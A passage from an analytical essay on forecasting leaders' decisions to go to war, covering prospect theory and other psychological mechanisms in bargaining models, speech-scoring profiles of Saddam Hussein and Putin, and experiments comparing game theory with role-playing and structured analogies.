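Until now A has valued half of the territory at half of the whole. Suppose he instead values each share at its square. The whole is still worth 1 to him, but half is worth only 0.25, so he would rather have an even chance of getting everything than be sure of half. War is still worth 0.45 to him, but he now needs a sure share of 0.67 to match it, because 0.67 squared is 0.45. B will still concede up to 0.80, so the range of possible deals shrinks from 0.45–0.80 to 0.67–0.80. If A valued shares at their fourth power, he would need 0.82, which is more than B will concede, so no deal would be possible.

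A ruler's taste for risk would have to be extreme to cause war by itself, since on the fourth-power scale he values half of the territory at only about 6% of the whole. A milder taste for risk is dangerous mainly when he is also overconfident. If A values shares of the territory in proportion to their size, he would have to overrate his chances of winning by more than 35 percentage points to rule out a deal. If he values shares by their square, overrating his chances by about 19 points is enough.

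Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. They also mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

A ruler's reference point alone can determine how much he demands. Suppose A feels gains and losses by their square roots, so that losing a quarter of the territory hurts half as much as losing all of it. If he thinks of himself as starting with nothing, war is worth 0.45 to him, which is his 60% chance of winning everything minus the 0.15 cost of fighting. The square root of 0.20 is also about 0.45, so he will prefer any share above 0.20 to war. If he thinks the whole territory is already his, every compromise is a loss. War then has an expected loss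 of 0.55, which is the 40% chance of losing everything plus the cost of fighting. Giving up 0.30 of the territory hurts about as much, so he will fight rather than accept less than 0.70.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite Stein's account of why Egypt attacked Israel in 1973. Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula six years before, but President Anwar Sadat still judged his position against the time when Egypt held it. He therefore accepted risks that the Israelis, who had the wrong model of him, did not expect. McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* applies prospect theory to four decisions in American foreign policy.

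Prospect theory also applies to the side that has to make concessions. Kahneman and Renshon expect people to resist giving up what they hold, even in a fair exchange. B may therefore offer less than 0.80, while A, who feels robbed, demands more.

A modeller can include risk acceptance by changing how a leader values each outcome, but to forecast with prospect theory he must identify the leader's reference point before the crisis. Sadat's case shows that the modeller cannot simply assume this point is the territory the leader currently holds. One clue is whether the leader talks about recovering something or acquiring it. The leader's past gambles are weaker evidence, because a risk that paid off looks like good judgement. Driedger and Polianskii note that Russia's earlier actions abroad, such as the cyber-attacks on Estonia in 2007, could have reflected a taste for risk or "plain calculated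 brazenness".

### Ideology and a place in history

In an interest-based model, a leader can want anything, including the triumph of his religion or a place in the history books. In Fearon's model, wanting a territory more does not by itself prevent a deal. Ideology is more dangerous when it makes a leader want something that no deal can give him.

Suppose A thinks future generations will honour him for conquering the territory but not for gaining it through talks. If that honour is worth 0.25 to him, victory is worth 1.25, and the smallest share he will accept rises from 0.45 to 0.60. If the honour is worth more than about 0.58, he will demand more than B would concede.

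Caring about posterity can also make a ruler more sensitive to his country's decline. In Powell's example, A attacked a rising rival only if he cared enough about the long run. A ruler who cares about his country's position decades after his death has more reason to fight now than one who only wants a few quiet years in office.

A leader's professed beliefs can mislead, so a forecaster would have to look at what he has already sacrificed for his cause. Law & Liberty's *What Does a Truly Rational Statesman Look Like?*, a review of a book by the political scientist Brian Rathbun, discusses Cardinal Richelieu, who took France into the Thirty Years' War without regard to religious principle, although his office might have suggested he would fight for Catholicism.

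### Status and anger

Some people care more about coming out ahead of others than about what they get themselves. In *Homo Diplomaticus*, Rathbun, Kertzer and Paradis used a questionnaire that can identify such people by asking respondents to divide points between themselves and a stranger. A competitive person would rather get 500 points while the stranger gets 100 than get 570 while the stranger gets 300.

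If A cares only about how far ahead of B he is, then B's losses in a war count as gains for him. War leaves A with 0.45 and B with 0.20 on average, a lead of 0.25. A share of 0.625 would give him the same lead without a war, so he will refuse anything less. If B also cares only about how she compares with A, she will concede no more than 0.625, and the range of deals shrinks to that single point. The waste of war no longer gives the two rulers a reason to settle, because neither minds a loss that the other matches.

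Kahneman and Renshon report that people may also think less of an offer because it comes from a rival. A modeller can include this by subtracting from the value A places on any deal that B proposes. If the modeller is right, A might accept the same terms from a neutral mediator.

A leader who acts on his sense of what is fitting is much harder to represent in this kind of model. If he thinks an insult must be answered, he is not choosing between outcomes, so he may attack whether he expects to lose 0.15 or 0.60. After the attack, a modeller can assign a huge payoff to answering the insult, but only by inferring it from the decision the model was supposed to explain. This matters for policy too, because threatening heavier sanctions should deter a leader who weighs outcomes but may have no effect on one who feels obliged to act.

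Anger can also cause a leader to make choices that no set of payoffs would reproduce. A leader who prefers war to talks, and talks to waiting, should also prefer war to waiting. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that emotion may lead people to break this rule. If the leader instead prefers waiting to war, no set of payoffs can rank the three options.

To foresee an attack of this kind, a forecaster would need to know what the leader considers an intolerable insult, and whether he has retaliated for such insults before, even when doing so hurt his interests. A sudden rage is almost impossible to predict. It is also unlikely to cause an invasion that takes months to prepare, although a lasting grievance could.

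### Leaders who reason like the model

Interest-based models may work better for some leaders than for others. In *Reasoning of State*, Rathbun argues that scholars assume leaders find the best means to their ends, but don't ask whether leaders think carefully enough to do so. Leaders who do think carefully, whom Rathbun calls realists, question their intuitions, deliberate before important choices and revise their views as new information arrives. He contrasts them with romantics such as Churchill and Ronald Reagan, who relied on intuition and believed strongly in their own power to shape events.

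In *The Rarity of Realpolitik*, Rathbun concludes that few leaders reason with detachment about international politics. His main example of a leader who did is Otto von Bismarck, the realist who unified Germany under Prussia. Bismarck often had to act against strong opposition at home. If international pressures forced every leader to reason as he did, other Prussian politicians should have seen the same opportunities.

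Rathbun, Kertzer and Paradis also studied these differences in a laboratory game that resembles Fearon's model. Players made each other offers, with a costly lottery in place of war. The player making the offers had a 30% chance of winning the lottery at first and a 70% chance later in the match. A rational, self-interested player should therefore make generous offers while weak and stingy ones once strong.

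Players whose questionnaires showed them to be both self-interested and fond of hard thinking adjusted the most in the first seven matches. Self-interested players who disliked hard thinking adjusted much less at first, but had caught up by the last eight matches. Over the whole game, self-interested players who liked hard thinking earned roughly two-thirds more points than those who disliked it.

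The result supports Rathbun's claim that people differ in how strategically they reason, but it also shows that practice reduces the difference. Leaders rarely get to practise decisions about major wars. Law & Liberty's reviewer thinks such classroom experiments are too little evidence for claims about all cultures and periods. He also points out that Churchill, the supposed romantic, could be very cold-blooded, as when he ordered the destruction of the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in 1940.

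A forecaster could check whether a leader has changed his mind when the facts changed, and trust an interest-based model more if he has. But that would not be a reason to expect peace, because a leader can reason coldly and still go to war, as Bismarck did.

### A mechanism for every outcome

With so many mechanisms to choose from, an analyst can find one to fit any outcome. He can explain an attack as an attempt to recover a loss, and restraint as the also well-documented tendency to avoid departing from the status quo. Optimism can explain either choice, since it can make a leader expect an easy victory or a successful negotiation. *Rationality in International Relations*, an article in International Organization, argues that psychological critics of rational choice have not offered a single alternative theory or specified when distortions are most likely. Hafner-Burton and colleagues concede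 that early research produced a "laundry list of biases".

Kahneman and Renshon reply that they found almost all the biases on the list make leaders more suspicious, more aggressive or less willing to compromise than an objective observer would think justified. If so, psychology does support a general prediction of more conflict than unbiased leaders would produce. But much of the evidence comes from experiments unrelated to conflict, and Kahneman and Renshon accept that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They also admit that the effect of optimism is less clear while a crisis could still end in either war or a settlement, which is when a forecaster most needs to know it.

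Hafner-Burton and colleagues answer the objection by studying how people differ rather than what people in general are like. Researchers can measure which people are more overconfident or more drawn to risk and test whether those people behave differently, as Rathbun and his co-authors did. This is a better answer because the researcher makes the measurement before he knows the outcome. It is much harder to do with a head of state, because he will not fill in a questionnaire.

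Findings about individuals are also hard to apply to governments. Powell (2017), in *Research Bets and Behavioral IR*, points out that most theories of international relations are about states, ministries and parties, whereas the experiments are about individuals. A cabinet may correct its members' biases or reinforce them. The problem is smaller in a personal dictatorship, where a forecaster can concentrate on one man, though usually with less access to him. James W. Davis, a political scientist at the University of St. Gallen, argues that a theory that assumes people act as if they had a certain bias can sometimes be useful even if they don't actually think that way. Such a theory would still have to make a prediction that could turn out to be false.

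Jervis recommended that decision-makers decide in advance what evidence would count for and against their beliefs. Forecasters could apply the same rule by writing down which mechanism they expect to matter, how strong they think it is, and what the leader will do if they are right. Jervis thought his own field was not ready for this, because most scholars were unsure what their theories implied.

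## Whether a leader's public words show what he believes

Researchers who cannot test a head of state have to infer his beliefs from his words and record, a method they call measurement at a distance. Most of the words they can get are public, and a leader has many reasons to say things in public that he does not believe.

### The case against listening

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, like B's claim in Fearon's model that she would fight over everything. A ruler's statement that a province is sacred to his nation may be no more informative, since he may believe it or may just be trying to get a better deal.

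Leaders also speak to several audiences at once. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave a speech asking Americans to support his policy in Vietnam. North Vietnam, which was then holding secret peace talks with the United States, denounced the speech as a trick to undermine the talks (Katagiri and Min, 2018, *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*). A foreign analyst can likewise mistake a speech meant for voters for a move against another government.

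Many scholars put more weight on a leader's actions than on his words. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo describes the view that a large change in arms policy, such as a state cutting its own forces, is credible evidence of the state's intentions because it changes what the state can do.

A leader who publicly threatens war may lose face or even office if he backs down, so one school of theorists expects public threats to be more believable than private ones. But this only applies to fairly specific threats. A leader who publishes an essay about medieval history commits himself to very little, and he can drop the subject without being accused of backing down.

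The cheap-talk objection is weaker when a leader is describing his general outlook than when he is making demands. A ruler who overstates his demands to get a better deal has less reason to pretend for twenty years, to every audience, that the world is hostile. If researchers have records of what he said in private, they can compare them with his public statements to check whether he is pretending.

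### Turning speeches into scores

To compare a leader's public and private words, researchers often score both for his operational code, which is his beliefs about how hostile politics is, how much control he has over events and which means work best. Nathan Leites introduced the idea in a study of how the Bolsheviks negotiated, which he wrote after the Second World War to help the US government. Alexander George later reduced the idea to ten questions, and Stephen Walker and others found a way to answer them by counting verbs.

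Dyson and Parent (2017) explain the procedure in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*. A coder, now usually a computer program, looks for sentences in which someone does something to someone else, records whether the speaker's own side or another party is acting, and scores the verb from −3 to +3. Punishing scores −3, threatening −2, opposing −1, supporting +1, promising +2 and rewarding +3. In a book of interviews from 2000, Putin said of the war in Chechnya, "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The sentence scores −3 as an action by his own side, because using force counts as punishing.

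A speech's overall scores combine many such sentences. Suppose the speaker's side acts in ten sentences, seven cooperative and three hostile, and others act in six, two cooperative and four hostile. On a scale from −1 to 1, the score for his own approach is 70% minus 30%, or 0.40, and the score for how friendly he thinks others are is 33% minus 67%, or about −0.33. The score for his belief in his own control is the share of all sixteen actions that he attributes to his own side, or about 0.63.

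Leadership trait analysis, a method developed by Margaret Hermann, works similarly. To measure how complex a leader's thinking is, the program compares how often he uses words like "approximately" and "possibility" with how often he uses words like "absolutely" and "certainly". These scores mean little alone, so researchers compare them with other leaders' scores.

A program that scores a leader's words gives the same text the same score every time, but the score can still misrepresent what he believes. A ruler who says his army is protecting civilians in a neighbouring country would probably score as cooperative even if the army had just invaded it. An article in War on the Rocks that applies the method to Putin claims only that speech reflects how the speaker sees the world "at least to some extent".

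A program that scores a leader's speeches may also be measuring a speechwriter's beliefs. Some researchers prefer to score the leader's answers to questions, while others still prefer prepared speeches because he has had time to consider them and no interviewer has steered him. Dyson and Parent scored both for Putin and found him slightly more cooperative in prepared remarks, probably because these included polite welcomes to visiting leaders. The difference was too small to change how he compared with other leaders, which suggests that speechwriters did not greatly distort his scores. However, aides can also brief a leader before an interview, and he knows that the public will hear his answers as well as his speeches.

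### Saddam Hussein on tape

When American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, they captured a large collection of Iraqi state records, including recordings of his private meetings. Woods, Palkki and Stout published transcripts of some of these recordings in *The Saddam Tapes*. Saddam was a main participant in the conversations on about 2,300 of the tapes. He wanted a record of what his ministers promised him, and he did not expect outsiders to hear it.

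In 2014 the political scientists Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh used these records to test whether his public words matched what he said in private. They collected 330,000 words from his speeches and interviews on foreign affairs between 1977 and 2000, and 58,000 words from private conversations. They used a program to score both sets and compared the results with the average for 110 political leaders.

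| Measure | Average leader | Private, all topics | Public, all topics | Private, on the US | Public, on the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How friendly others are | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| How cooperative his own side is | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| His control over events | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Complexity of his thinking | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

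Saddam sounded much the same in public and in private. He saw the world as hostile, favoured hostile methods and was confident that he could shape events. The main difference was that he spoke in more black-and-white terms in public. Dyson and Raleigh compared his public and private scores on the four measures, both for his speech as a whole and for what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel. In thirteen of the sixteen comparisons, the two scores were on the same side of the average. They concluded that outsiders can infer a leader's private beliefs from his public speech.

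Dyson and Raleigh found the largest gap between Saddam's public and private words when he discussed Iraq's conduct towards the United States. In public he described that conduct as fairly cooperative, scoring 0.37. In private he talked more about hostile acts than cooperative ones, scoring −0.14. The gap is more than three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much leaders typically differ from one another. Dyson and Raleigh treat it as a difference of degree, because he scored as more hostile than the average leader both in public and in private. But an American analyst who relied on his speeches would have badly underestimated how aggressively he talked in private about dealing with the United States. The private sample on this subject is only about 7,000 words, so the true gap may be smaller.

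Very few of the tapes date from 2002 and 2003, so they help little in judging what Saddam said as his last war approached. He may also have been performing for his ministers. His party did not always follow its public doctrine in private. Middle East Forum's *Do Tyrants Heed Their Minions?* describes a closed meeting in 1986 where its leaders discussed opening a dialogue with the Muslim Brotherhood, while the party insisted on secularism in public life.

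Dyson and Raleigh caution that knowing a leader's worldview is far from knowing whom he will attack and when. A leader may hate a neighbouring state for decades but be too prudent to attack it.

### What Cold War records add

American presidents also taped themselves. *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs*, a 2009 study by Jonathan Renshon, makes a similar comparison using President John F. Kennedy's words. Dyson and Parent cite it, along with the Saddam study, as evidence that public speech is a usable source. But the same scoring method shows that Kennedy was belligerent in private at the start of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A leader's public and private beliefs may match on average but still differ in a crisis, when a forecaster most needs them to match.

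For most leaders, historians have written minutes but no tapes, and minutes are less reliable. In *Minutes of History*, Gibson (2022) compared secret recordings of four National Security Council meetings under Kennedy and Nixon with notes taken by people in the room. Some notes were much more detailed than others, and Gibson stresses how hard it is to write down an animated conversation as it happens.

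Katagiri and Min asked which Soviet signals worried the White House during the Berlin crisis. The crisis began in November 1958, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, and lasted until 1963. The researchers gathered over 18,000 documents, including American diplomatic cables reporting what Soviet officials said in private, translations of public Soviet statements, and internal White House papers. They classified about 1,900 passages by hand for signs of Soviet willingness to use force, then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also counted 91 hostile acts, most of which held up military convoys.

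Hostile acts worried the White House more than threats did. In the long run, each hostile act was associated with an increase in White House documents expressing worry equal to about 12% to 15% of the weekly average. The increase was 5% to 8% for a private threat from a senior Soviet official and 2% to 3% for a public threat, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. Katagiri and Min think public statements have less influence because they are noisier, since there are far more of them and they are aimed at many audiences.

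The White House may have been wrong to discount Soviet leaders' speeches, so its doing so does not show whether they meant what they said. But evidence from the Soviet side suggests that some public threats were hollow. The historian Vladislav Zubok, working from primary documents, concluded that Khrushchev's 1958 ultimatum was "ninety percent improvisation". Khrushchev withdrew it by the following May. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, his successor Leonid Brezhnev did not intend to fight the United States and expected the Americans to see through his fierce public language, but they put their forces on high alert.

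Khrushchev's words still revealed something about what he wanted. He issued a second ultimatum over Berlin in June 1961, and in August East Germany closed the border inside the city and began to build the wall. An analyst who believed his stated aim but doubted his deadlines would have predicted his actions better than one who believed or dismissed everything he said.

### Putin's essay of July 2021

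If Putin resembled Saddam and Khrushchev in this respect, his public words should have been a fair guide to how he saw Ukraine but a poor one to his plans. He stated his view of Ukraine most fully in his essay of 12 July 2021, *On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians*. He traced the two peoples to a common origin in the ninth century and attributed much of their separation to foreign powers and Soviet policy. He accused the West of turning Ukraine into an "anti-Russia" and wrote that "true sovereignty of Ukraine is possible only in partnership with Russia", a line that the Taipei Times quotes in its account of the months before the war.

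Little of this was new. In his March 2014 speech announcing the annexation of Crimea, Putin called Russians and Ukrainians one people and complained that the Bolsheviks had given Ukraine large parts of historical southern Russia. In 2008 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that he had told President George W. Bush at a closed NATO meeting that Ukraine was not even a state. If the report is accurate, he had said much the same in private thirteen years before he wrote the essay.

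This consistency makes it more likely that Putin believed what he wrote. A reader could also infer from the essay that he wanted to keep Ukraine tied to Russia and out of the Western camp. The Warsaw analysts at OSW even found a veiled military threat in it. But the essay gave no date and did not show whether Putin would use force, or how much. A ruler with these views might have annexed the Donbas, put economic pressure on Ukraine, funded friendly politicians or marched on Kyiv. Putin also wrote that Ukraine's citizens would decide what their country should be, just as he had assured Ukrainians in the 2014 speech that Russia did not want to divide their country.

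Even a sincere essay may be weak evidence of whether war is coming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler in Putin's position has a 10% chance of launching a large invasion within a year. If he is going to invade, there is a 60% chance that he will publish such an essay first, and if he is not, there is a 30% chance that he will publish one. The essay should then raise the estimated risk of invasion to about 18%. If he is equally likely to publish it either way, the estimate should stay at 10%, even if he believes what he wrote.

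Putin's statements were less useful for predicting when he would attack Ukraine because he had expressed similar views both in years when he attacked and in years when he did not. Hitler went to war for aims he had published in *Mein Kampf*, but a forecaster would also need to know how many leaders published such aims and never went to war for them. Some readers, including Karlin, expected an invasion partly because of Putin's ideas, but they could not have worked out its timing from those ideas alone.

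Putin's tone in his other public appearances that year was misleading. In the spring, American intelligence suggested that he might use his annual address on 21 April to make the case for military action, according to the Taipei Times. The speech was much milder than expected. He hardly mentioned Ukraine when he met Biden in Geneva in June, then published the essay four weeks later. It attracted some notice in London and Washington, but attention soon shifted to the chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan.

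Moscow's direct statements about its plans were false. Thiers notes that it denied several times that it intended to invade. In March 2014, Putin also denied that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were Russian, then admitted in April that Russian troops had been there. He had been open about his grievances for years, but he lied about military operations while they were under way.

### Profiles of Putin from before the invasion

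Fiona Hill and Clifford Gaddy, who wrote a 2013 biography of Putin, would have advised taking the essay seriously. They found "nothing contrived or secret about his goals" and thought he usually stated them directly. A forecaster who agreed would still have needed to know what Putin was willing to do to achieve those goals. Researchers had tried to learn this from his speech.

Dyson and Parent produced the most extensive of these profiles. They scored over a million words Putin spoke on thirteen foreign-policy topics between becoming acting president and the end of 2016, and compared him with eleven leaders of major powers and five leaders of what they call rogue states, such as Saddam's Iraq. Putin scored 0.48 on how friendly he thought the political world was. The major-power leaders also averaged 0.48, while the rogue leaders averaged 0.15.

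Putin's speech was far more hostile on terrorism and Chechnya. He also attributed more control to his own side, scoring 0.34, against 0.26 for the major-power leaders and 0.18 for the rogues. Dyson and Parent interpret this as a preoccupation with order, which they link to his time as a KGB officer in Dresden. In 1989, crowds threatened his post there, and the Soviet forces nearby said they could do nothing without orders from Moscow, which was silent.

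Putin also scored much higher than the major-power leaders on what the method calls risk orientation, at 0.34 against 0.19. The score measures how far a leader's verbs about his own side fall into a single category, which has little to do with willingness to gamble. A leader who talked only of rewarding his neighbours would get the highest possible risk score.

Dyson and Parent also used the scores to ask whether Putin was a long-term strategist or an opportunist. Mearsheimer had called him a first-class strategist and explained the 2014 intervention as resistance to Western expansion. If Mearsheimer was right, they reasoned, Putin's language about the West should have been hostile before the intervention. But his friendliness score for the United States, the European Union and NATO averaged 0.54 before 2014 and fell to 0.22 only in 2014 to 2016. They also compared what he said about Ukraine,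 NATO and the United States before and after the end of February 2014, and again found that he became more hostile after the intervention. NATO made up less than 3% of what he said about foreign policy. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador who had listened to years of presidential meetings and calls, did not remember NATO expansion ever coming up.

They concluded that Putin was an opportunist who brought up NATO afterwards to justify himself. That is possible, but how often a leader mentions something is a weak measure of how much he cares about it, and Putin may have disguised his hostility while he still hoped to get something from the West. It matters more to a forecaster that the scores gave no warning of the seizure of Crimea. The comparison pooled the 21 months before the intervention, so it could have missed a change in the last few weeks, but a change that late would have given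 forecasters very little notice.

The profile did not predict a large war either. It portrayed a leader who was businesslike when things went well and willing to use violence when he feared disorder, and it suggested that Western governments could compete with him on some issues and cooperate on others. Dyson and Parent pointed out that an opportunist is hard to predict without knowing how he sees his circumstances. A reader of their profile might have expected another quick response to an upheaval, like the seizure of Crimea after Ukraine's president fell in 2014. But Russia spent months preparing the 2022 invasion, and no comparable upheaval in Kyiv preceded it.

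An earlier profile by Dyson, from 2001, fits the invasion somewhat better. He argued that Putin dealt normally with those who followed accepted rules but considered violence acceptable against those who broke them, such as the Chechen rebels. A forecaster would have had to know that Putin had come to see Ukraine's government in the same way to predict an attack from this profile.

Thiers reported only after the invasion that Putin's beliefs had changed drastically. She compared his scores for 2000 to 2016 with those for two speeches on Ukraine from 21 and 23 February 2022. In the speeches he saw the world as more hostile, was less confident of reaching his goals and attributed more to chance. He had also moved from cooperative methods towards threats and punishments. Thiers suggests that he had learned from years of rivalry that cooperation did not work.

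The change may be partly due to what she compared. The earlier scores covered many topics over sixteen years, and Dyson and Parent had shown that Putin's hostility varied greatly by topic. The two speeches were about a single enemy that he was about to attack. Almost any leader would sound more hostile in such a speech than he usually does. To find out whether the method could have given a useful warning, researchers would have to score what Putin said about Ukraine month by month through 2021, and do the same for the years in which he did not invade.

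## Experiments that compare ways of forecasting decisions in conflicts

Researchers can compare forecasting methods by giving several groups disguised descriptions of past conflicts and counting how often each group predicts what really happened. Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington, did this in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). He compared game theorists with people who used only their own judgement and people who acted the conflicts out. He had reviewed earlier research and found many opinions on whether game theory could predict real conflicts, but no empirical evidence.

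### Six conflicts in disguise

Green studied six real conflicts. In one, Dutch artists occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. In another, American football players threatened to strike unless they received 55% of gross revenues. The others concerned nurses' pay, an investment by British Steel, a plan to sell appliances through supermarkets, and a drug company whose interests clashed with those of its customers.

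Neutral observers who knew each case wrote a short description of it that stopped before the decision and usually changed the names. Participants chose the outcome they thought most likely from a list, and Green counted a forecast as correct if it matched what had happened. Someone choosing at random would have been right 27% of the time on average.

Green looked for game theorists by writing to 558 addresses, mostly from the membership of the Game Theory Society and the readers of a newsletter on dynamic games. Twenty-one people sent him 99 usable forecasts. Half of them had worked with game theory for more than six years, and they spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Another 290 participants, mostly students, made 207 forecasts using their unaided judgement.

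The remaining 933 participants took part in what Green later called simulated interaction. Each received one role, such as a union negotiator or a mediator, then read the description and met the others in character. They bargained until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour, and the group's decision was its forecast. Most were students with no special knowledge of the conflict. They produced 158 forecasts, many from earlier research by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School.

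The game theorists were right in 37% of their forecasts, the people using unaided judgement in 28% and the role-players in 64%. These averages give each conflict equal weight.

The game theorists did better than unaided judges only because of the drug company case, in which 84% of their forecasts were correct, against 34% for unaided judgement and 76% for role-playing. The customers had no representative in this case, so the directors were deciding among themselves, without an opponent. The game theorist Herbert Gintis has argued that people pursue their own interests in anonymous markets but behave quite differently when they deal with one another strategically, and Green thought this might explain the result. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) left the drug company out and found that game theorists and unaided judges both scored about 28%, no better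 than guessing, while role-players scored 61%. A ruler who is considering an invasion does have an opponent, so the five other conflicts are a better guide to how well these methods might predict wars.

### Conflicts chosen to suit game theorists

In published comments on the study, Erev, Roth, Slonim and Barron, and separately Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) looked up which types game theorists had tried to predict and added three conflicts of those types: an employee's dispute over her pay grade, a hostile takeover bid between two American telephone companies, and a quarrel between Iraq and Syria over river water. He dropped the drug company case because it involved no interaction.

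| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' occupation | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
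| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Game theorists did somewhat better on the new conflicts than on the old ones, but across all eight conflicts they were only as accurate as untrained students. The comparison included 101 forecasts by game theorists, 354 by students and 105 from simulated interaction. Experience did not improve the game theorists' accuracy. Those with less than five years in the field were right in 38% of their forecasts, and those with more were right in 29%.

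Simulated interaction did better than the game theorists on all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. Comparing the methods conflict by conflict is more informative than counting forecasts, because ten simulations of the same strike are still evidence about only one strike.

People who study or manage conflicts did not expect this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators, conflict managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction and 30% for novices using their judgement.

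A single simulation was still wrong 38% of the time. But the most common result across all simulations of a conflict was correct in seven of the eight cases, while the most common forecast among game theorists was correct in only three. A simulation draws on several people, whereas a game theorist forecasts alone, but pooling the game theorists' forecasts did not make them as accurate as the simulations.

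### Imagining the other side

Experts are often told to predict an opponent's decisions by putting themselves in his place. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduates, whom they treated as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party would see the situation, then predict the decision. This method is called role thinking, and participants do not act out the roles.

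The naval postgraduates were right in 31% of 101 forecasts and the students in 33% of 107. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

The earlier experiments are evidence against relying on game theorists' judgement, but they do not support having an analyst try to think like the leader instead. The analyst may understand better what the leader wants and still be unable to work out what happens when the other side refuses, makes a counter-offer or reacts angrily.

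Green and Armstrong think simulated interaction works because it is more realistic. Extra information about the roles does not seem to explain its accuracy, since Armstrong and a colleague had found earlier that giving role descriptions to unaided forecasters did not make them more accurate. Role-players may also acquire some of the biases of the people they represent. In an experiment that Green describes, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the same account of a legal dispute after assigning half of them to each side. The two groups then disagreed about what a fair judgement would be. Someone who imagines both sides in turn may miss this disagreement.

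Each role-player also reads only his own role, so a simulation can reproduce some of the private information that Fearon considered a cause of war. But none of these experiments separates the possible explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for instance by letting some groups see every role.

### One threat of war

Only the dispute between Iraq and Syria in 1975 involved a threat of war. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow to Iraq, which depended almost completely on the river. Both governments were moving troops to the border, and Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam. Saudi Arabia then called the two sides together. Participants had to predict whether Syria would release more water, which it did, or Iraq would bomb the dam or declare war.

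Nine of the ten simulations ended this way, and six of the eight game theorists predicted it. With so few forecasts, this difference is little evidence that simulated interaction is the better method, because if the two were equally good, it would lead by at least this much about 41% of the time. The simulations differed more from the forecasts of students who used their own judgement, about half of which were of an attack. Conflict experts using unaided judgement did no better than the students, with four of eight forecasts correct.

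These results suggest that acting out a crisis may prevent some false alarms. They cannot show whether it would warn of a real invasion, because the threat was not carried out. Someone who knew only that most threats of war are not carried out could also have predicted this outcome.

The football dispute is a closer parallel to a war that did break out, because a strike, like a war, harms both sides, and they still have to reach a settlement afterwards. The players stayed out for most of the season. Fifteen of the 17 game theorists predicted a strike, but they were evenly divided over whether it would be short, medium or long, so only five of the 17 (29%) were right about its length. Six of the ten simulations correctly predicted both the strike and its length.

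Armstrong gives another example of failed bargaining, a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. The estimated chance that the contract would be cancelled was 12% with unaided judgement and 42% with role-playing. The contract was cancelled, so the Brier scores are 0.77 for unaided judgement and 0.34 for role-playing (lower is better). Agreement was still more likely according to the role-plays, but Armstrong argues that they would have justified preparing for a cancellation.

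Armed forces have also used role-playing, but the accuracy of such exercises is hard to measure. According to Knowledge at Wharton, senior American officers used it during the Vietnam War to test bombing North Vietnam, and found that not bombing would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing. The government ignored this result, so nobody could find out whether it was right.

### Asking experts for similar cases

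Experts can also improve on their unaided judgement by recalling similar conflicts systematically. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to list as many past cases as they could, rate how similar each was to the conflict being forecast, and match each case's result to one of that conflict's possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast, so the experts did not make the final prediction themselves.

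Over the same eight conflicts, this method was right in 46% of 97 forecasts, compared with 32% of 106 forecasts by experts using unaided judgement. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. In the dispute between Iraq and Syria, the method was right in 11 of 12 forecasts.

Green and Armstrong suspect that people who aren't asked to list several similar cases stop searching once they find one that supports what they already expect. In late 2021, a forecaster who looked only at the Russian build-up of the previous spring would have expected the troops to go home, while one who looked only at Georgia in 2008 or Crimea in 2014 would have expected an attack. If both had listed all three cases, they would have had to explain why one was a better match than the others, though this would not have settled the matter.

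### Objections and replies

Green defined game theory as "what game theorists do when faced with practical forecasting problems", which need not involve solving a formal model. He asked the game theorists how they had reached their forecasts, then had five economics students rate the answers from 0 to 10 for signs that the writer had applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts with ratings of at least 3 were right 42% of the time and the rest 37%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In 2005 Green accepted that he had no evidence that anyone had built a formal model, and that one could therefore say he had not tested game theory itself. He also did not test Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model, which its inventor claims is highly accurate.

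Some game theorists declined to take part because they thought the task was unsuitable. One wrote that what would happen "depends on the psychology of the players" and that this was not a subject for mathematics. But 72 of the 90 who gave a reason for declining said they were too busy.

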